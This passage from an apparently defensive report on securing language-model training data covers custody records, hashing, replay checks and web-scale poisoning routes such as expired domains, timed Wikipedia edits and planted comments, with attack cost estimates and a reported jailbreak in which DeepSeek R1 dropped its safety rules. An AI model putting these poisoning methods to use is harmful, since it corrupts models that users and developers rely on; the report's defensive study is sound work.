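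xAI, which now goes by SpaceXAI, is trying to overturn the California law. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its arguments. It says that the law compels speech, in breach of the First Amendment, is too vague, and would take its trade secrets without compensation. California replies that it wants only high-level facts about a product and that the company hasn't identified a secret it would have to reveal. A district judge refused on 4 March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, and criticised the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The Ninth Circuit heard the company's appeal on 18 November and had not ruled by 28 November. The duty remains in force for now. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency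 laws* describes legal experts' concern that a ruling for the company could undermine other transparency laws too.

Researchers who support AB 2013 told the court that undisclosed data can hide benchmark contamination and illegal material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). They are right, but a high-level summary would rarely expose either. The law probably does more good inside the company, because a laboratory can't publish its datasets' owners and collection dates unless its vendors disclose them. In *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act*, the lawyers Sharron, Waldmann Agarwal and Fattal (2026) advise companies to audit the provenance of their training data. Neither law requires a developer to report whether anyone could have tampered with its training data.

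### Lawful data can still be poisoned

The freelancer who planted the cinnamon recipes could have signed a valid assignment of rights. A careful attacker would want to, because missing paperwork might get the lot rejected. A complete set of contracts still helps the laboratory in two ways.

The check also helps the laboratory identify who was responsible for a problem. If it later finds "copper Tuesday" in 200 pairs, it can look up who signed for them. If one writer signed for them all, the likely culprits are that writer and anyone who could use the writer's account or edit the pairs afterwards, and the other 99 writers are probably innocent. If the data had come from a pirate library, the laboratory would have nobody to ask and would not know who had uploaded the file.

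The contracts can also reveal additions. Suppose an intruder adds 200 pairs after the writers have finished, so that the lot has 40,000 pairs but the writers' contracts and invoices account for only 39,800. A lawyer who insists on an assignment for every pair would find the other 200 without knowing anything about backdoors. The same check would miss an intruder who reworded 200 existing pairs, because every pair would still have an owner and the totals would match. A chain of rights records who owned the text, not who edited it, so the laboratory needs a record of the text at each step to detect changes in wording.

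## Recording where data came from and proving it has not changed

A cryptographic hash, or fingerprint, is a short code that a program computes from a file's contents, and it makes a change in wording easy to detect. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into a 64-character code. Replacing "nutmeg" with "cinnamon" in a recipe produces a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. Hashes are also small. Those for the 7.75 billion web documents that the K2 Team graded would take up about 250 gigabytes, roughly 1% of the size of the text.

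### The custody record, step by step

The vendor should hash each item when its writer submits it, before a reviewer or a program can edit it. At delivery, the vendor lists every file and its hash in a manifest. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends including the exact version and origin of each source, token counts, and any processing of the data. The vendor then signs the manifest with a private key, a number that only the vendor holds, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Without a signature, an intruder could alter a file and put its new hash in the manifest. The laboratory should get the public key separately from the data, for example when it signs the contract, because an intruder who can replace the files could also replace a key that came with them.

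A thief with the private key can sign anything, and malware like that in the LiteLLM attack could copy the key from an ordinary file. The vendor can keep the key in a hardware device that never releases it. The vendor can also send the laboratory hashes of writers' work each day as they submit it, so a forged manifest would not match the hashes the laboratory already has.

When the lot arrives, the laboratory computes the hashes again and compares them with the manifest. It should check for missing and extra files as well as changed ones, because adding a file of poisoned recipes wouldn't change the other files' hashes. It then copies the lot to write-once storage, which prevents files from being overwritten or deleted before a set date. This can conflict with a court order to destroy pirated books or personal data. One solution is to keep the hashes and logs permanently but let two authorised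 people jointly delete the text and record the legal order in the log.

People will still need to correct mistakes. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which five other US and allied agencies co-wrote, recommends that the person who makes a change sign it, and that the new version become a new entry instead of replacing the old one. The laboratory should also require a second person to review the changed text itself and approve it, because a summary such as "fixed typos" may not show what changed. Two-person approval stops a lone insider or a thief with one stolen login, but not two people working together.

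Programs make most changes to training data. Cleaning, deduplicating and reformatting the data all produce new files with new hashes, so the vendor's manifest is no longer enough to verify the data after the first step. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's approach and calls the record of these steps lineage. Each entry should contain the hashes of the input and output files, the program's version and settings, and the name of whoever ran it. If the program always gives the same output for the same input, another team can rerun a step and check that the hash matches.

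An intruder might rewrite the log as well. To make this visible, each entry can include the hash of the one before it:

$$h_i = H(e_i \,\|\, h_{i-1})$$

Here $e_i$ is the text of entry $i$, $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. Anyone who alters an old entry has to recompute every later hash, and the last one will no longer match a copy kept elsewhere. The laboratory should therefore send the latest hash each day to someone outside the data team.

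The last step links each training run to the exact data it used. The run's record contains the hashes of the files the training program read, the order in which it read them, the code version, and the hashes of the starting and finished models. It also needs the mixture weights, which set how often the program draws on each source. The Coalition for Secure AI gives an example of 80% from high-confidence sources, 15% from trusted news and 5% from forums. Someone who raised the forums' share to 20% would quadruple the model's exposure to any poisoned forum data without changing any files.

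A training run may use billions of documents, so its record can hold a single hash for all of them, called a Merkle root. A program hashes each document, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. A change to any document changes the root. Proving that one document was among 7.75 billion takes about 33 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

### Tracing one altered file

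Suppose the 40,000 cooking pairs arrive in 40 files, and the laboratory's records for file 17 look like this, with each hash cut to four characters.

| Date | Event | Hash of file 17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | The vendor signs the manifest | 9f3a |
| 3 March | The laboratory checks the delivery | 9f3a |
| 5 March | A program that removes duplicates reads the file | 9f3a |
| 5 March | The program writes a shorter version | 41c7 |
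| 9 March | The training program reads the shorter version | d02b |

The log explains the change from 9f3a to 41c7, so that change is fine, but the training program stops because nothing explains d02b. The other 39 files match their records. Someone must have altered file 17 inside the laboratory between 5 and 9 March, so the vendor's original delivery was not the cause.

An engineer reruns the duplicate-removal program on the write-once copy, gets a file with the hash 41c7, and compares it with the altered one. Ten recipes in the altered file have changed, and each now mentions a copper Tuesday and recommends cinnamon. The storage log shows that one account wrote to the folder on 7 March, though someone may have stolen the owner's login. The laboratory blocks the account, restores the file, and searches its run records for the altered file's hash, d02b, in case an earlier test run used that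 file without checking the hash.

The intruder was able to change the file because the laboratory kept the shorter version in an ordinary shared folder. The laboratory should have put that version in write-once storage too, since an attacker can choose the copy with the weakest protection.

### Poison that is there before the first hash

These records would not reveal the original cinnamon pairs, which the freelancer wrote before the vendor hashed anything. A matching hash proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody hashed it, not that it was sound at that point. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, New Zealand's edition of guidance from eight countries, gives the same warning about checksums, hashes and digital signatures.

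App Annie could have hashed and signed its altered estimates, and its customers would have confirmed that they had received exactly what App Annie sent. Hashing earlier leaves less time for undetected tampering, but text has to be written before it can be hashed, so a hash cannot reveal falsehoods that were in the text from the start.

Even if the laboratory discovers the freelancer's pairs later, it can still use the custody record to find every model that trained on them, including any that used them at a different stage than planned.

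### Naming the model that wrote the text

For synthetic data, the record must name the model that generated each document, because the model's influence may not be visible in the text. Nobody could have spotted the German in the number lists that Clarke and colleagues used, but a record of the generating model's instructions would have given a warning.

A name such as "GPT-OSS" doesn't identify precisely enough which model generated the data. For a model that anyone can download, the vendor should record the hash of the model file. A commercial provider can change the model behind a name, so the vendor should record the dated version and the time of each request. In both cases, the vendor should also keep the prompts, any standing instructions, the source material, and a note of who edited the output.

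If a laboratory records which model wrote each synthetic document and someone later finds a backdoor in one of those models, the laboratory can look up that model's documents and retrain without them. Otherwise, it would have to suspect all its synthetic text.

If a vendor says it generated documents with a downloadable model, the laboratory can check by regenerating 50 of them with the same model, prompts and settings. It shouldn't require identical hashes, because small numerical differences between chips can change a word, and the rest of the text may then differ too. If none of the 50 resembles its original, the vendor probably used a different model or didn't keep accurate records.

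### Three formats for the record

A build attestation is a signed statement of how a file was made. The best-known format, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), was designed for software. For the cooking lot, an attestation could show that a particular version of the duplicate-removal program turned file 9f3a into file 41c7. Google is adapting SLSA and an internal system, Binary Authorization for Borg, to its AI work.

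A bill of materials lists the components of a product. It became important for software after the discovery of Log4Shell, a flaw in the widely used component Log4j. Chaudhuri and colleagues explain that Log4j could be up to twelve layers deep in a program's dependencies, so companies struggled to find and update everything that contained it. A laboratory faces the same search if a vendor reports a break-in and the laboratory needs to know which models used that vendor's recent deliveries. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now cover datasets and models as well as software.

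The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, designed its Data Provenance Standards specifically for data. The standards cover who issued the dataset, where and when the data originated, how it was collected, and which consents and licences apply. IBM has tested them on data for its own models.

| Format | What it records | Adoption | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build attestation (SLSA) | Inputs, process and output, with a signature | Google, and public registries of software packages | Writers, consents, and whether the inputs were sound |
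| Bill of materials (SPDX, CycloneDX) | The datasets, models and software that went into a product, and their licences | Common for software, much newer for datasets | A tamper-proof account of how each item was made |
| Data & Trust Alliance standards | Issuer, origin, dates, collection method, consents, licence and intended use | Tested by IBM | Hashes of individual files, and a history of edits |

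A laboratory could reasonably use the Alliance's fields for the vendor's description of a lot, attestations for its own processing, and a bill of materials that a program produces from the run records. If a vendor will provide only one thing, a signed manifest is more useful than any of these three, because the laboratory can check it without trusting the vendor's description.

Whichever format a laboratory chooses, many data publishers won't fill it in. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets, which found that only 30.9% of dataset repositories had a description that wasn't empty, although these accounted for 95% of downloads. *SIEVE* also checked the documentation of five popular code datasets and found that only one fully covered licences. Hugging Face lets people sign the models they upload, but Chaudhuri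 and colleagues reported in 2024 that few did, probably because managing the keys is tedious. A laboratory has more influence over a vendor it pays and can make the manifest a condition of payment.

### What governments recommend

The NSA guidance has the most detail on custody. It recommends a signed ledger that people can add to but not rewrite, and signatures that would withstand a future quantum computer. The developer should check the data store's certificate before each training run and, if the check fails, abort the run and audit the whole store. The agencies also recommend a hash check on every download, which would catch web pages that had changed since someone listed them in a dataset.

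Some of the agencies' other advice is weaker. They suggest that buyers require suppliers to certify that their data is free from known compromise, but even the cooking vendor could truthfully sign such a certification. They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples so that the model forgets them. Given the experiments by Souly and colleagues, this is a poor defence against backdoors. The NSA document dates from May 2025, five months before those results, and is mainly for organisations that use AI rather than frontier laboratories.

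Australia's cyber agency revised the more recent eight-country guidance in March 2026 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. They added a section on quarantine, which recommends that organisations keep outside data on isolated systems and scan it for poisoning and malicious content before moving it (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026). The agencies also want organisations to keep a bill of materials for their AI systems. They consider preventing data risks often more effective than detecting them, which seems right given how few documents a backdoor may need.

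NIST's finalised *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) gives high priority to protecting training data from unauthorised changes and recommends continuously monitoring the data's integrity. It gives medium priority to collecting provenance records for a model's components, and suggests only that organisations consider publishing the provenance of training data. Most data governance is outside its scope.

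NIST's newer work is unfinished. Some of it has unfamiliar titles because an executive order of 29 September 2026 told US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. NIST is reviewing comments on its draft *Cyber SI Profile*. According to the National Law Review, the profile would extend supply-chain checks to data provenance and integrity. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* will eventually include security controls for AI developers, but so far NIST has released only an outline of the overlay for predictive AI. Hamin's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft catalogue of attacks and defences, came out on 9 November and is open for comment until 18 December.

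Banerjee and Aarne consider auditable data records one of four main defences of a model's integrity, and judge all four significantly underdeveloped. They want NIST to write voluntary frameworks with concrete technical guidance on protecting AI systems throughout development. For now, a laboratory has to work out many details itself, such as how long to keep old versions and who may approve a change.

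### Certificates from public random samples

A manifest can't show that data is good, but a buyer could ask for a certificate based on a sample. The vendor might choose a clean sample, however. SIEVE, which Mbodji and colleagues propose for code datasets, prevents this by fixing the version of the dataset and then using a public random number to choose the records. Volunteers check these records with a program whose version is also fixed, and reviewers repeat the checks. Anyone can replay the process and challenge the result.

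Each certificate covers one property, such as whether the code in a record will build. It gives a range for the share of records that fail. If $t$ is the number of records checked and $\hat p$ the share that failed, the upper limit is the largest failure rate $u$ that satisfies

$$t\left[\hat p\ln\frac{\hat p}{u}+(1-\hat p)\ln\frac{1-\hat p}{1-u}\right]\le\ln\frac{2\log_2(2t)}{\delta}$$

The left side measures how badly the rate $u$ fits the results, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of error, for example 5%. The right side grows slowly with $t$ to allow for people checking repeatedly and stopping when they like the result. A dataset passes if the upper limit is no higher than the buyer's tolerance.

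Mbodji and colleagues illustrate this with 7 failures in 2,500 records and a tolerance of 0.5%. They put the upper limit at 0.48%, so the dataset passes. But their formula gives about 0.83%, which would leave the result undecided until volunteers had checked more records. The mistake doesn't undermine the method, but it shows why a buyer should recompute a certificate.

Certificates work much better for common faults than for backdoors. To certify that fewer than ten of the 40,000 cooking pairs are poisoned, volunteers would have to check about 25,800 pairs and find nothing. The result would also be useful only if their program could recognise poison, since a program that looked for broken formatting would pass all the cinnamon recipes.

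SIEVE is still a research plan. Mbodji and colleagues interviewed 18 researchers and engineers about problems with code datasets, but they report no deployment, no costs and no certificate for a real dataset. The interviews suggest a need for shared checks, since people often abandoned a bad dataset without telling others what was wrong.

### Replaying parts of the training

A run record shows what data the training program was supposed to read. An outside company doing the training could write an honest-looking record and train on something else. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by having other people repeat randomly chosen parts of the run.

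The customer first publishes the starting model, the data, its order and all the settings. The company trains the model, saves a copy at regular intervals, and publishes a Merkle root of the saved copies so that it can't change them later. The intervals that a committee will repeat are drawn at random only after the root is published. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the committee won't get exactly the same model. The committee instead compares gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model during training, and rejects the interval if the differences exceed those that Su and colleagues measured in honest runs.

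The check caught every form of cheating tried in the checked intervals, including changing a single token of the input. It was also tested against a simulated attacker who knew the rules and made the largest changes that would still pass. This attacker changed 86% of the targeted answers from Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, when the check was absent and none when it was in place.

The system requires modest extra computing time and storage. For a run of a million steps, with a copy saved every 2,000 steps and a committee that repeated 5% of the intervals between copies, it added 14.3% to the computing time. The saved copies take 46.5 gibibytes of storage, compared with 90.6 tebibytes if one were saved after every step. Su and colleagues calculated these figures for training only 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's parameters, or about 0.6% of the model. They also tested honest replays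 with about a billion trainable parameters, but give no comparable figures for them.

Checking 5% of the intervals is enough to deter a company that cheats throughout to save money, but it is a weak defence against sabotage. The committee repeats 25 of the run's 500 intervals, so an attacker who slipped ten poisoned examples into one interval would have a 95% chance of escaping. Su and colleagues rely on a deposit that the company loses if the committee catches it. They calculate that about $493 would be enough in this setting, but losing that amount would not deter a foreign intelligence service. A laboratory worried about sabotage would have to repeat most of the run, which would cost nearly as much as training the model.

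### Cryptographic proof of the training data

A cryptographic proof can cover every step of training without anyone repeating it. Akgül and colleagues use zero-knowledge proofs, which let a company prove that it followed a declared procedure without revealing the data. The proof links the finished model to a public starting model, a manifest of the data and the training rules. The rules can include quotas, so a company could prove that it had used no more than a fixed number of examples from a source it couldn't vouch for.

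The finished proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than 200 milliseconds to check. Akgül and colleagues report that producing it takes much longer, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step with small adapters and inputs of 2,048 tokens. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would therefore take between 47 and 87 hours. The simplified arithmetic required for the proof also makes the model slightly worse at predicting text, raising perplexity by 2% to 3%.

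These figures need independent confirmation. The paper contains long passages on Wi-Fi sensing and eavesdropping on keystrokes that have little to do with its subject, which makes the rest harder to trust. Even if the figures are right, they apply to adapters, not to pre-training on trillions of tokens. A laboratory that hires another company to train a small adapter could try replay or a cryptographic proof now. For pre-training, a laboratory still has to rely on hashes, logs and control over who can change the files.

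## Judging scraped web data that has no vendor

Common Crawl has no contract with the people who wrote the pages it collects, and a laboratory can't send them all a questionnaire. A hash can't show whether a page's content was trustworthy when the crawler saved it. But the laboratory can estimate how much work a stranger would have to do to get a given number of documents into the training data, and then make that work harder.

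### Expired domains and timed edits

Most early research on data poisoning assumed that the attacker could already change the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identified two cheap ways for an outsider to do so.

One attack works on datasets that are only lists of links. A large image collection can take up hundreds of terabytes, and its maintainers may have no right to copy the pictures, so they publish web addresses with captions and let each user download the images. Some of those addresses are on expired domains, and anyone can buy such a domain and put a different picture at the old address. At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. Even a new dataset can have this weakness. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released, the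 expired domains behind 0.1% of its images could have been bought for less than $1,000.

Carlini and colleagues bought a few expired domains from each of ten datasets and counted the visitors, without serving any images. In six months, they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. To test the effect of poisoning, they swapped images in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. They swapped 1,000 images for each of ten target images, and the model misclassified six of the targets.

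The other method is to edit a Wikipedia article just before it is copied for training data. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic copies of the whole encyclopedia, and a copy keeps whatever was on the page when it was made. The copying program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could predict when it would reach a given article, usually to within about 30 minutes. About a third of the corrections they studied took more than an hour. They estimated that well-timed edits could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles, and a median of 8.2% in the other languages they checked. These are theoretical upper limits, because Wikipedia would block an account that edited thousands of articles in a day.

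The defences are simple. The maintainer of a list of image links can publish a hash of each image so that users can discard any that have changed. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over 24 hours, which would protect about 90% of them from a single badly timed edit. It could also hold each copy for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would cut the vandalism in the copy by four-fifths.

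Six of the ten datasets now provide image hashes, and the most popular download tool can check them. But three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Checking hashes also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million images in one older collection, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the mismatches probably had innocent causes, such as resizing. LAION-400M's maintainers made the hashes optional because many users would rather have the extra images.

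Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had used the expired-domain attack and found none. In one dataset, only one domain had both a new owner and different images, and the new owner was showing advertisements.

Neither defence works well for Common Crawl, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and no editor to undo a malicious change. Common Crawl saves the text itself, so buying a domain later can't alter an old crawl, but an attacker can still buy one before the next crawl. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting only material that appears on many sites, but an attacker who owns many sites could get around this.

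### From a web comment to the training data

An attacker doesn't need to own a site at all if it lets strangers post comments. In July 2026, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* introduced HALFLIFE, a method for estimating how often planted text reaches the final training data. Graf and colleagues multiplied three probabilities:

$$P(\text{included}) = P(\text{page has comments}) \times P(\text{comment is extracted}) \times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

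Researchers scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4%. They then replaced real comments in the saved pages with their own short questions and answers, which averaged 37.5 words. A standard program for turning web pages into plain text kept 71.9% of the planted comments. They then ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open pre-training dataset. The filters checked things like length and repetition, then language, then quality, and 5.5% of the pages passed all of them.

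The product is $0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$, or about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the data, the number that was enough to plant a gibberish backdoor.

That figure counts random pages, 96.6% of which have no comments. An attacker's program would skip those pages and post only about 6,300 comments, which would take less than five days at one a minute.

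Other assumptions also make the attack look easier than it is. A separate count in the paper's appendix found that only about 23% of pages with comment systems accepted posts without an account. Applying that share would raise the number of pages to about 820,000, though this is only a rough guide because the appendix numbers don't match the main sample. The attacker also needs the crawler to return to the page after the comment appears, but the estimate starts with pages that Common Crawl had already saved.

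More importantly, Graf and colleagues simulated the injection. They altered saved copies of other people's pages and posted real comments only on their own test sites, with anonymous commenting switched on. This was the ethical choice, but it means that no spam filter or blogger had a chance to delete the injected text.

The planted comments were also much shorter than the documents in the gibberish experiment. At roughly 50 tokens each, 250 comments contain about 3% as much poisoned text. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need to post more than 200,000 comments to match that experiment, or write much longer ones, which might survive less often.

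The filters barely distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones, and one comment that passed claimed that there is no gravity in Australia. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. Graf and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rewrite the planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived, but this didn't significantly improve survival. That makes sense, because the filters grade the whole page and a comment is a small part of it.

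### Why advertisements failed

Common Crawl usually doesn't capture automated advertisements, even though anyone can buy them and they seem like an easier way to put text on other people's pages. The server usually sends a page with an empty slot and a script, which the reader's browser runs to fetch the advertisement. Common Crawl doesn't run scripts. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in its files and found no text advertisements.

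They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. Most of the ad slots filled, but about three-quarters of them displayed the ad in a separate frame, so its text never became part of the page. Another 5.6% put text on the page, but it was mostly Google's suggested links, with some stray code, and advertisers had written none of it. Sponsored articles might still work, but the site's owner has to approve them, so they would be harder to place in large numbers.

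### Rewriting and post-training

Many developers now have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. Graf and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o-mini paraphrase poisoned pages in the style of Wikipedia. Paraphrasing removed nearly all the crude attacks. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, and answers that repeated the question word for word survived in 1.0%. Harmful answers survived 70% of the time, but the trigger meant to unlock them survived only 6.7% of the time. Opinions were much harder to remove, and a claim that one company was better than its rival survived in 65.3% of documents.

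Rewriting therefore looks like a fairly good defence against backdoors that depend on an unusual string of text, and a poor one against propaganda. It protects only the rewritten text, so a laboratory that also trains on the original pages loses much of the benefit.

Graf and colleagues also trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over another, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to a sentence favouring the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. The table gives the increase over a clean model, in percentage points, when 0.1% of the training tokens were poisoned.

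| Model size | After pre-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The post-training used clean examples of chat and safe behaviour, and the remaining preference in the two largest models may be noise. Reducing the amount of poison helped much less than post-training did. With a hundredth of the poison, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points after pre-training.

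This is reassuring about opinions, at least in small models, but much less so about backdoors, because the command-running backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted survived post-training almost unchanged.

### Who has tried it, and what happened

A chatbot can repeat planted text because its developer trained on it or because the chatbot found it in a live web search while answering. News stories often confuse the two. The difference matters because a developer can block a bad site from search immediately but can't easily remove its influence from a trained model. Timing often shows which happened, since a model can't have learned from a page that went up after its training data was collected. Testers can also switch off search and see whether the chatbot still repeats the text.

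Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a writer who spent 20 minutes on a made-up web article about the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating its claims. Despite the title, the chatbots almost certainly found the article through search, because 24 hours is far too short for it to have reached them through training.

#### DeepSeek R1

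The evidence for a successful attack on DeepSeek R1's training data is weaker than Banerjee and Aarne suggest. Their source is *Poison in the Pipeline*, a blog post by two people involved, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025). R1 dropped its safety rules when a user asked it to look up Pliny's work and follow the example, even though R1 had no live internet connection. Pliny had a public code repository of jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their rules) for more than 25 models. Figueroa and Pliny concluded that DeepSeek must have trained on it.

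That could well be true, because developers often train on public code repositories. But the blog post's only evidence is the model's behaviour. R1 might have learned about Pliny from other text and complied with the request, or it might have complied with many similar requests. Repeating the request with an invented name would have been a useful check. Even if the repository was in the training data, it may have ended up there without anyone targeting DeepSeek.

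According to The Stack, Pliny described a similar trick on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max that used the model's search tool to fetch text planted online months earlier. Some observers called this training-data poisoning, but a researcher at the security company Cato Networks classified it as indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a model reads while it works.

#### State-linked websites

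The Pravda network is a group of pro-Kremlin websites that republish Russian state media and other friendly sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) cites research finding that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more for models than for human readers. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

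Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower rate. They put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeatedly and from two countries, and only 5% of the 416 answers supported the false claims. They criticise NewsGuard for using obscure questions, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation. In their own test, 8% of answers cited Pravda sites, nearly all of them from Microsoft's Copilot and in response to very specific questions. They blame "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, so searches return whatever else is available.

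Those citations suggest that the models used search, so both numbers provide little evidence about training. The two explanations also overlap more than Alyukov and colleagues suggest, because an attacker can deliberately fill the gap when a subject has few good sources. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that someone may create a data void artificially.

There is better evidence that the pages are at least available for training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, reports a search of Common Crawl for pages from the network's English site, which found 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The researchers couldn't test whether a model had learned from these pages, because the large open model they used, Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

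DFRLab could test older propaganda by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model reproduced a 2023 article from the Russian state outlet RT almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times, though the model may also have seen copies on other sites. Another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, had nearly 10,000 pages in the archive, but DFRLab couldn't get the model to reproduce any of them. The model may still have trained on those pages, but the result suggests that being in Common Crawl is not enough to ensure that it does. Articles from a Chinese operation, Glassbridge, failed at an earlier stage. Like the advertisements, they were loaded by scripts, so the crawler saved the pages without them. Press releases on the same group's sites used plain text, and the model had memorised at least one.

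*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that state media affects models through training. Its six studies found, among other things, that models are more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less press freedom. According to Giglietto's notes on the paper, about 1.64% of the documents in a large Chinese web dataset overlapped substantially with state media, and the researchers trained an open model further on such text to measure its effect. Governments mostly produce this material for their own citizens, so the paper shows that large amounts of one-sided text can influence a model, but not that anyone planned this.

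In some languages, state media makes up a large part of the web. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) identified 118 million state-media articles in FineWeb, a widely used collection of crawled text, and found that state media made up 17.8% of the Uyghur data. A laboratory that checks only the percentage of state media across all languages would miss such high shares in individual languages.

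#### The movement to poison crawlers

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began encouraging people to feed corrupted text to AI companies' crawlers. According to Futurism, a source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies. If so, they may know more than most attackers about what gets through the filters. There is no public evidence of how much of their text any company has collected, or that it has damaged a model.

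A Reddit group with the same aim had 46,000 followers by August, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Its members like to post that Vice President JD Vance died of rabies. In June the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written summary claiming that President Trump had also died of rabies after catching it from Vance. *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (Dellinger, 2026) attributes the error partly to the activists and partly to the AI muddling its sources. The false claim appeared in search results, so it isn't evidence of poisoned training data.

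But the group's posts will still be online for the next crawl. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* says the movement aims to make future models unreliable. A story about rabies will probably do little, because so much accurate news contradicts it. Other text would not counteract a false claim about something obscure, or a trigger phrase that nobody else uses.

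### Ranking sources by how open they are

A laboratory can't investigate 33 million domains, but it can sort them by what a stranger would have to do to add text to them. The ranking below starts with the most open sources.

| Source | What a stranger needs | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that need no account | A program that fills in forms | Remove them before extracting the text |
| Expired or newly registered domains | The registration fee | Wait until the site has appeared in several crawls under the same owner |
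| Forums and public code repositories | A free account | Limit the text from each account, and hold back new accounts |
| Wikipedia | An edit that lasts until the next copy | Use a delayed copy that includes later corrections |
| Sites whose own staff write everything | A job there, or a break-in | Check who owns the site, then use normal filters |

The ranking measures only how open a source is to outsiders, so the owner also matters. Pravda's sites would be in the last row because its own staff control them. *TildeOpen LLM* reports blocking known disinformation sites and domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. A blocklist helps only with sites that have already been exposed, and blocking all state media would remove much of the available text in languages such as Uyghur. For those languages, it may be better to limit the amount of state media than to block it all.

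The laboratory should also make its collection dates hard to predict. It could choose two crawls at random, several months apart, and keep only text that appears in both. This would remove short-lived edits and comments, but also recent news. It wouldn't remove a comment that stays on an abandoned blog for years. Graf and colleagues also suggest comparing crawls in the other direction and treating newly added user comments as riskier than the rest of the page.

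Removing comments would close the route they studied, wherever the software recognises the comment section. Most news sites and blogs would lose little useful text. On a programming forum the replies are the useful part, so the laboratory should keep them and limit how much it takes from each account.

### Measuring survival with harmless markers

The 5.5% survival rate applies to Dolma 3's filters, and the rate for another laboratory's filters could be much higher or lower. A laboratory can measure its own rate by planting harmless markers and counting how many reach the final data. The simplest method is to insert markers into saved pages before processing, as Graf and colleagues did. To include crawling and moderation in the test, the laboratory can post markers on live sites whose owners have agreed.

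The markers should read like ordinary comments, because filters may remove strange strings but keep fluent sentences. Each could mention an invented dish with a unique name, such as "Pellam's walnut soup". The laboratory would then search the finished data for these names, including in any rewritten text. It should use different names for comments, forums, new domains and pages that load their text with scripts, so that it can compare these routes into the data.

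It also needs a lot of markers. If the laboratory plants 3,000 comments and none survives, it can be about 95% confident that the true survival rate is below 0.1%. An attacker who posted 100,000 similar comments could still get up to 100 into the data, which is about the limit for pre-training. The people who maintain the filters shouldn't know the names in advance, or they may remove the markers without fixing the weakness. The laboratory should count the surviving markers and then delete them so that its model doesn't learn to recommend the soup.

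## Inspecting a dataset before training

Harmless markers measure how easily a stranger's text gets through a laboratory's filters. They don't reveal whether anyone has already planted something in the laboratory's data, so the laboratory also has to inspect each lot. It should start with automated checks, because these remove broken files and duplicates that would waste the reviewers' time.

### Format, duplicates and earlier lots

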